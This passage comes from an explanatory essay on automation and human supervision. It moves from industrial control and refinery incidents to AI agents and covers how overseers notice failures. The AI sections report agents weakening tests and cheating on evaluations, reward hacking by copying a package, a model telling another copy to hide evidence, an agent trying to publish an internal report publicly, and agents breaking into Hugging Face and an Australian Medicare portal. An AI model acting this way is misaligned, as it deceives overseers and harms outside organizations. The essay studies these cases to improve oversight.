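Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested a similar idea in 1996. People supervised automated engine checks in three 30-minute sessions while they did two other tasks. In the first 40 minutes, all groups detected few of the automation's failures. Some participants then did the engine checks themselves for ten minutes, and they detected significantly more of the automation's failures after it resumed. The experiment supports returning control to people at intervals, but its sessions totalled only 90 minutes, while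 plant operators work with the same machine for months or years.

Handing control to an unpractised operator also has risks, because the operator may control the process badly and a real fault may occur during the handover. Operators should have a safe period in which to practise, and they always need to know who or what is in control. Bainbridge warns that otherwise the same confusion can arise as in a human team with no clear division of responsibility.

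Test failures are meant to keep operators alert by giving them more failures to detect. In the example with one failure in 10,000 hours, a test every 100 hours would give the operator something to detect about every four days. There would be about 100 tests for each real failure, so an operator might reasonably assume that the next failure was another test. Operators therefore have to treat every apparent failure as real until they have checked it, which takes time away from other work.

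Trials of inserting targets into visual search tasks had mixed results. People already knew how to recognize these targets, so the trials are weak evidence about whether people would notice unanticipated failures.

Bainbridge considers it a mistake to make the automation itself fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. She cites a study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer aid because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. A test should therefore imitate a fault in the process or the sensors, and the operator should learn afterwards that it was a test. Deliberately wrong advice belongs in training. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, such training led students to check an aid more thoroughly.

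Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody knows about. Bainbridge recommends using events that the trainer knows but the trainee does not, so that the trainee practises a general strategy for unfamiliar problems. Written procedures cannot replace this practice, and she finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

### 7. Decide in advance whether to stop or continue

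A warning is useful only if people have time to act on it. Suppose the heater stops completely when it is −10 °C outdoors, and the room moves halfway towards the outdoor temperature each hour. After t hours its temperature is

T = −10 + 30 × 0.5^t

The temperature reaches 0 °C after about 95 minutes. An owner two hours away who gets an alarm by phone would arrive too late to protect the pipes, so the system needs a backup heater or a valve that drains the water automatically.

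Bainbridge's advice depends on how fast the process is and whether it can stop safely. If stopping is simple and cheap, the system should stop automatically. If the process can run for several minutes without harm while the operator works out what is happening, the operator can make the decision. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says they should not build the process.

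An aircraft in flight can't be made safe by switching it off, as a heater can, so its crew or its automation has to stabilize it. Operators can gain time by practising responses until they become automatic. If an emergency requires more actions than the operators can complete in time, the system has to perform some of them.

At Toledo, the pressure in the unstable tower had exceeded safe limits eight times by 15:00. Staff met between about 15:00 and 16:00 and, according to the CSB, considered shutting the tower down or putting it into *circulation*, in which oil keeps moving through the tower but no new oil enters. They chose neither. One participant summarized the meeting in an email but never sent it, and the night shift did not know that the two options had been discussed. The night coordinator told investigators that he had never seen the tower run in that state and had no technical guidance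 for it.

The night shift then removed all the light crude oil from the feed, which caused another upset. The level in the drum rose from 47% to 89% within five minutes. With the usual outlet already fully open, operators sent the excess naphtha to a unit that was supposed to be out of service. The naphtha overflowed into the fuel gas system, and smoke appeared at the first furnace about 11 minutes after the overflow began. A similar overflow in 2019 had less serious consequences.

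A rule written beforehand might have allowed the decision to be made under less pressure. It could, for example, require operators to stop the feed if the drum stays above its highest alarm level for 15 minutes while its outlet valve is fully open. They would not need to know the cause, since a high level with the valve fully open shows that the controller cannot correct the problem. At Milford Haven too, HSE lists attempts to keep a unit running when it should have been shut down.

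However, stopping can create new dangers. The tower at Toledo became unstable because staff had shut down another unit after the morning's leak. A state that is safe for one unit can severely disturb the units connected to it, so the rule has to cover those units as well. Unnecessary stops also reduce production and can lead managers to disable the rule. Designers need to weigh these drawbacks against the risks of continuing, and do so before operators are under pressure to keep the plant running.

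### Choosing open loop, closed loop or both

The same considerations affect which type of control to choose. In the table, a good model accurately predicts the result of a command, and a good sensor measures the result that matters. A delay is long if conditions may change before a correction takes effect. The recommendations follow from the behaviour of the heated room and the cases already described, but no experiment has tested the table as a whole. They apply only to plants that are stable on their own, because an unstable plant always needs feedback.

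| Model | Sensor | Delay | Cost of an unnoticed fault | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | None or poor | Short or long | Low | Open loop, with an occasional check of the result |
| Good | None or poor | Short or long | High | Open loop, with an independent test before anyone relies on the result |
| Poor | Good | Short | Low | Closed loop |
| Poor | Good | Short | High | Closed loop, with a display of control effort and margin and a second, different sensor |
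| Good | Good | Short | Low | Closed loop, with feedforward if a measured disturbance is large |
| Good | Good | Short | High | Both, with an alarm when the result differs from the model's prediction |
| Good | Good | Long | Low or high | Both: feedforward for measured disturbances and gentle feedback for the rest; if the cost is high, also an independent monitor |
| Poor | Good | Long | Low | Closed loop with small, slow corrections |
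| Poor | Good | Long | High | Closed loop with small, slow corrections, an independent monitor and a fixed limit for stopping |
| Poor | None or poor | Short or long | Low | Open loop, with a person who checks and adjusts the result |
| Poor | None or poor | Short or long | High | Neither until the model or the sensor improves |

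## AI agents: who notices when they go wrong

An *AI agent* is a language model that acts through software tools over many steps. It can search the web, edit files, run programs or send messages, and may take dozens of actions between two instructions from a person. Anthropic's study of how people use its Claude models, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions agents take through the company's programming interface. Much of the data on supervising agents also comes from software engineering.

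### Plans and replies

Suppose a user asks an agent to move 50 files to a new storage service. The agent could write all 50 commands in advance and run them without reading the results, which would make it open-loop with respect to the files. If each command works 98% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all 50 work is

0.98^50 ≈ 36%

The agent's list of commands looks the same either way.

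A closed-loop agent reads the service's reply after each command and tries again if it finds an error. If retrying fixes nine in ten failures, each file has a 99.8% chance of arriving, and the chance that all 50 arrive rises to about 90%.

An agent can correct only the errors that show up in the feedback it reads. Suppose it sends files to a service that replies "received" before checking their contents. The agent is closed-loop with respect to the reply, but it is still open-loop with respect to the contents. To find out that some files are damaged, it would have to open them at their destination.

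### Where the comparison with a thermostat fails

A thermostat compares the room temperature with a set point that stays where the occupant puts it. An AI agent works from a request in words, such as "make this report clearer", and its interpretation can change as it works, so there may be no fixed target to compare the result with. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

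Engineers also lack a model of the plant, which for an agent may be a company's files or the whole internet. Without one, they can't calculate a loop gain or a stability limit, and a monitor can't calculate a residual. They can still make some narrow predictions, such as that moving 50 files should leave 50 more at the destination. They can also still build a monitor that learns normal behaviour from records.

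The most serious difference is that an agent may be able to change its own measurement. A thermostat can change its reading only by changing the room's temperature. A controller that could also warm the thermometer could raise the reading from 15 °C to 20 °C either way, and warming the thermometer would take much less heat. The worker in the nitroglycerin factory who held the thermometer under the cold tap also changed the reading without changing the temperature it was meant to measure. An agent that has to make a program pass its tests can repair the program or, if it has permission to edit the tests, weaken them.

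### Working around an error

An agent that encounters an error can often reach its goal another way, which is useful but can mask the fault. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which Claude's upload of a report to an internal drive failed. Claude then tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do.

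Without the check, the report would have been available to its readers, and the user might not have learned that the drive had failed. The workaround would also have made an internal report public, which would have done more harm than the fault. A heating controller can compensate only by adding heat, but an agent can choose from too many actions for designers to list in advance.

There is less evidence on how often agents then report success as if nothing had happened. METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI models, noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tended to conceal misbehaviour. Incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to hide evidence. These cases show that the problem exists, but neither METR nor Anthropic gives a rate for masked errors.

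Like a thermostat, an agent leaves evidence of its control effort. Its log contains failed commands, repeated attempts and changes of method. But the user may read only the final summary, which the agent writes. A separate program could list the failed commands and changes of method beside that summary.

### Passing the test without doing the task

METR measures a model's ability by its 50% *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored *cheating*, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

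| Scoring of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The estimate varies by a factor of more than 20 depending only on how cheating is scored, and METR considers none of the figures robust. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated leaves no data for several informative long tasks, while scoring them as failures may understate what the model could have done honestly. Even the lowest estimate depends on METR's ability to detect cheating, because any cheating it missed counted as success. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, but warns that the wording of the instructions can affect the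 rate.

A similar problem can arise when developers train a model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that had to recreate a software package. It obtained the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward. Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, so it acts as an outer feedback loop with the grader as its sensor. If the grader accepts a copied program, training reinforces copying. OpenAI found that complex cheating of this general kind became more frequent during one training run, and that training then reinforced it.

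Developers can look for cheating in a model's *chain of thought*, the text it produces while working towards an answer. If they trained the model to keep signs of cheating out of this text, it might learn to cheat without writing about it. METR therefore approves of OpenAI not training against the chain of thought. Similarly, the water depth was a good check on the *Royal Majesty* because the autopilot did not control it.

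METR finds it partly reassuring that OpenAI detected and reported the misbehaviour. If future models showed much less visible misbehaviour, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection. Fewer alarms could therefore mean that the model is better behaved or that the monitor is missing more, and METR says conventional testing before release cannot determine which. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

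### Two incidents and who noticed them

Two incidents in 2026 show how long an agent's misbehaviour can go unnoticed outside such tests. In both, OpenAI was running internal evaluations when its agents gained unauthorized access to another organization's computers.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, noticed the first incident before OpenAI did. The agents broke into its servers around 11 July, and by 16 July it had stopped them and announced the intrusion. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and its staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had already begun containing the intrusion when the two companies made contact. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports from an OpenAI conference talk that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked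 Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

According to OpenAI, one of its teams had already seen an agent using the internet without permission in late May. On 5 July, staff opened a security incident after the agents caused an outage, but the leaders of that response did not understand the significance of the agents' earlier activity. They repaired the service, and the evaluations resumed. The repair removed the most visible symptom, much as feedback does, but left the cause in place. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's technical report as showing that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings.

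Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that, at OpenAI's request, an outside review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, covered only 7 to 13 July. The account of the signs in May and the alert on 19 July therefore comes from OpenAI itself.

The second incident involved a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents that a minister presented to parliament in November.

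| Stage | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gain access | About 11 July | 19 June |
| First organization to notice | Hugging Face, by 16 July | OpenAI, by 12 August |
| OpenAI knows its agents did it | 20 July | By 12 August |
| Affected organization learns of OpenAI's role | 20 or 21 July | 11 September |
| Time from access until both know | 9 or 10 days | 84 days |

OpenAI found the Medicare access about 54 days after it happened, while reviewing records of past evaluations and training runs. It took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency responsible, and the email then sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox that the agency checked once a day. OpenAI attributed the 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. The government's own systems had not detected the access.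 Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying an investigation would examine why.

OpenAI had the evidence in its records for almost eight weeks before anyone there noticed it. A check during the evaluations could have shortened that delay, but not the slow notification that followed. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in October that the company now monitors its tests in real time, with an alarm for unintended use of the internet. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that he said this had let OpenAI notify the state of New South Wales of another intrusion within 48 hours. That is a large improvement, but it is only one case and rests on the company's own account.

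In November the Australian government accepted a review's recommendation to make AI companies report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament that they could still choose whether to notify.

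### Approving each action

A user can supervise an agent more closely by having it request approval before each action. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The high approval rate does not prove complacency, since most requests are probably safe. Users may also read plans more carefully because they come up less often and cover more of the work.

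In an experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a programming task and, once in each session, replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused only 13.6% of these commands. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This resembles the vigilance decrement, although testers who clicked through requests quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50.

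Anthropic ran the same commands through its automated check, which blocked 89% of them. Anthropic's published totals are enough to calculate how the two sets of decisions overlapped.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The check missed 116 commands. The testers would have caught about 16 of them if their decisions had been independent of the check's, but they caught only six. Using both would therefore have reduced the misses only from 116 to 110. The commands the check missed were also harder than average for people to recognize.

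Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers worked in a test environment where a mistake would have few consequences for them. The comparison also used only dangerous commands, so it does not measure how often the check blocks safe ones. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, agrees that constantly asking people for approval does not make them safe, but points out that the check still lets through 11% of dangerous commands.

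### Interrupting and reviewing

Experienced users often stop approving actions one by one. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for newer users.

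Anthropic interprets the increase in interruptions as a change in how people supervise, from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but part of the increase may occur because users who have turned off approvals can no longer object by refusing a request, so they interrupt instead. Many interruptions also don't involve noticing a fault. About 17% occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 32% the user supplied missing technical information or corrections. The data come from one company, whose own model classified the reasons, and exclude errors that nobody noticed.

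People can still notice an agent's mistakes when they review its finished work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its output with AI. The number of *pull requests* (proposed changes to a program that colleagues can examine before accepting them) grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

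| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

If these percentages start from the same period as the growth in volume, people commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and programmers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The automated review may have been good enough to replace some of the human review. But someone has to notice a defect before reversing the change that caused it, so the share of reversals would also be low if people were overlooking defects. He and colleagues acknowledge that their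 measures miss some defects and problems with later maintenance. They also regard this company as a favourable case because it embraced AI and did not limit spending on the tools.

### Why people may not know when to step in

*Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) extends Bainbridge's argument to AI. Endsley describes an "automation conundrum" much like the lumberjack effect, then sets out five ironies:

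1. AI is still not very intelligent.
2. The more intelligent and adaptive it is, the harder it is for people to understand.
3. The more capable it is, the less people do to compensate for its shortcomings.
4. The more intelligent it is, the harder it is to see its limits and biases and to know when to use it.
5. The more naturally it communicates, the harder it is to judge whether to trust it.

The first is the most dated, since Endsley's examples include the ChatGPT of 2023, while METR's lowest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is 11.3 hours. The other four would become more serious as agents improve. The fifth is especially relevant to an agent's final summary, because a fluent account of a failed task can read just like one of a successful task.

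To step in at the right moment, people also need to know when they have lost track of what the system is doing. Endsley cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found very little correlation between people's actual awareness of a situation and their own rating of it. In a study of Tesla drivers, 46% said Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported more complacency. Both can be true at different times, since a driver who doesn't have to steer can look around more or pay less attention.

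Endsley argues mainly from earlier research on automation, and the paper predates most data on agents. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users would contradict Endsley's argument only if those users were interrupting at the right times.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, detect anomalies and unexpected performance, and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, stop the system safely, and remain aware that they may rely too much on it, a tendency the article calls automation bias. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

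An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. An agent that ranks job applicants would generally count as high-risk, while an ordinary programming assistant would not.

Article 14's requirement to detect anomalies is the hardest to meet when the system is an agent, because an overseer who sees only the agent's summary may see nothing anomalous. Awareness of automation bias is a weaker safeguard, since earlier research found that training and instructions do not prevent the bias. Article 14 does not set a minimum share of failures that an overseer must catch. A provider could measure the share an overseer catches by inserting known failures, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands, but the result would apply only to the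 kinds of failure the provider thought to insert.
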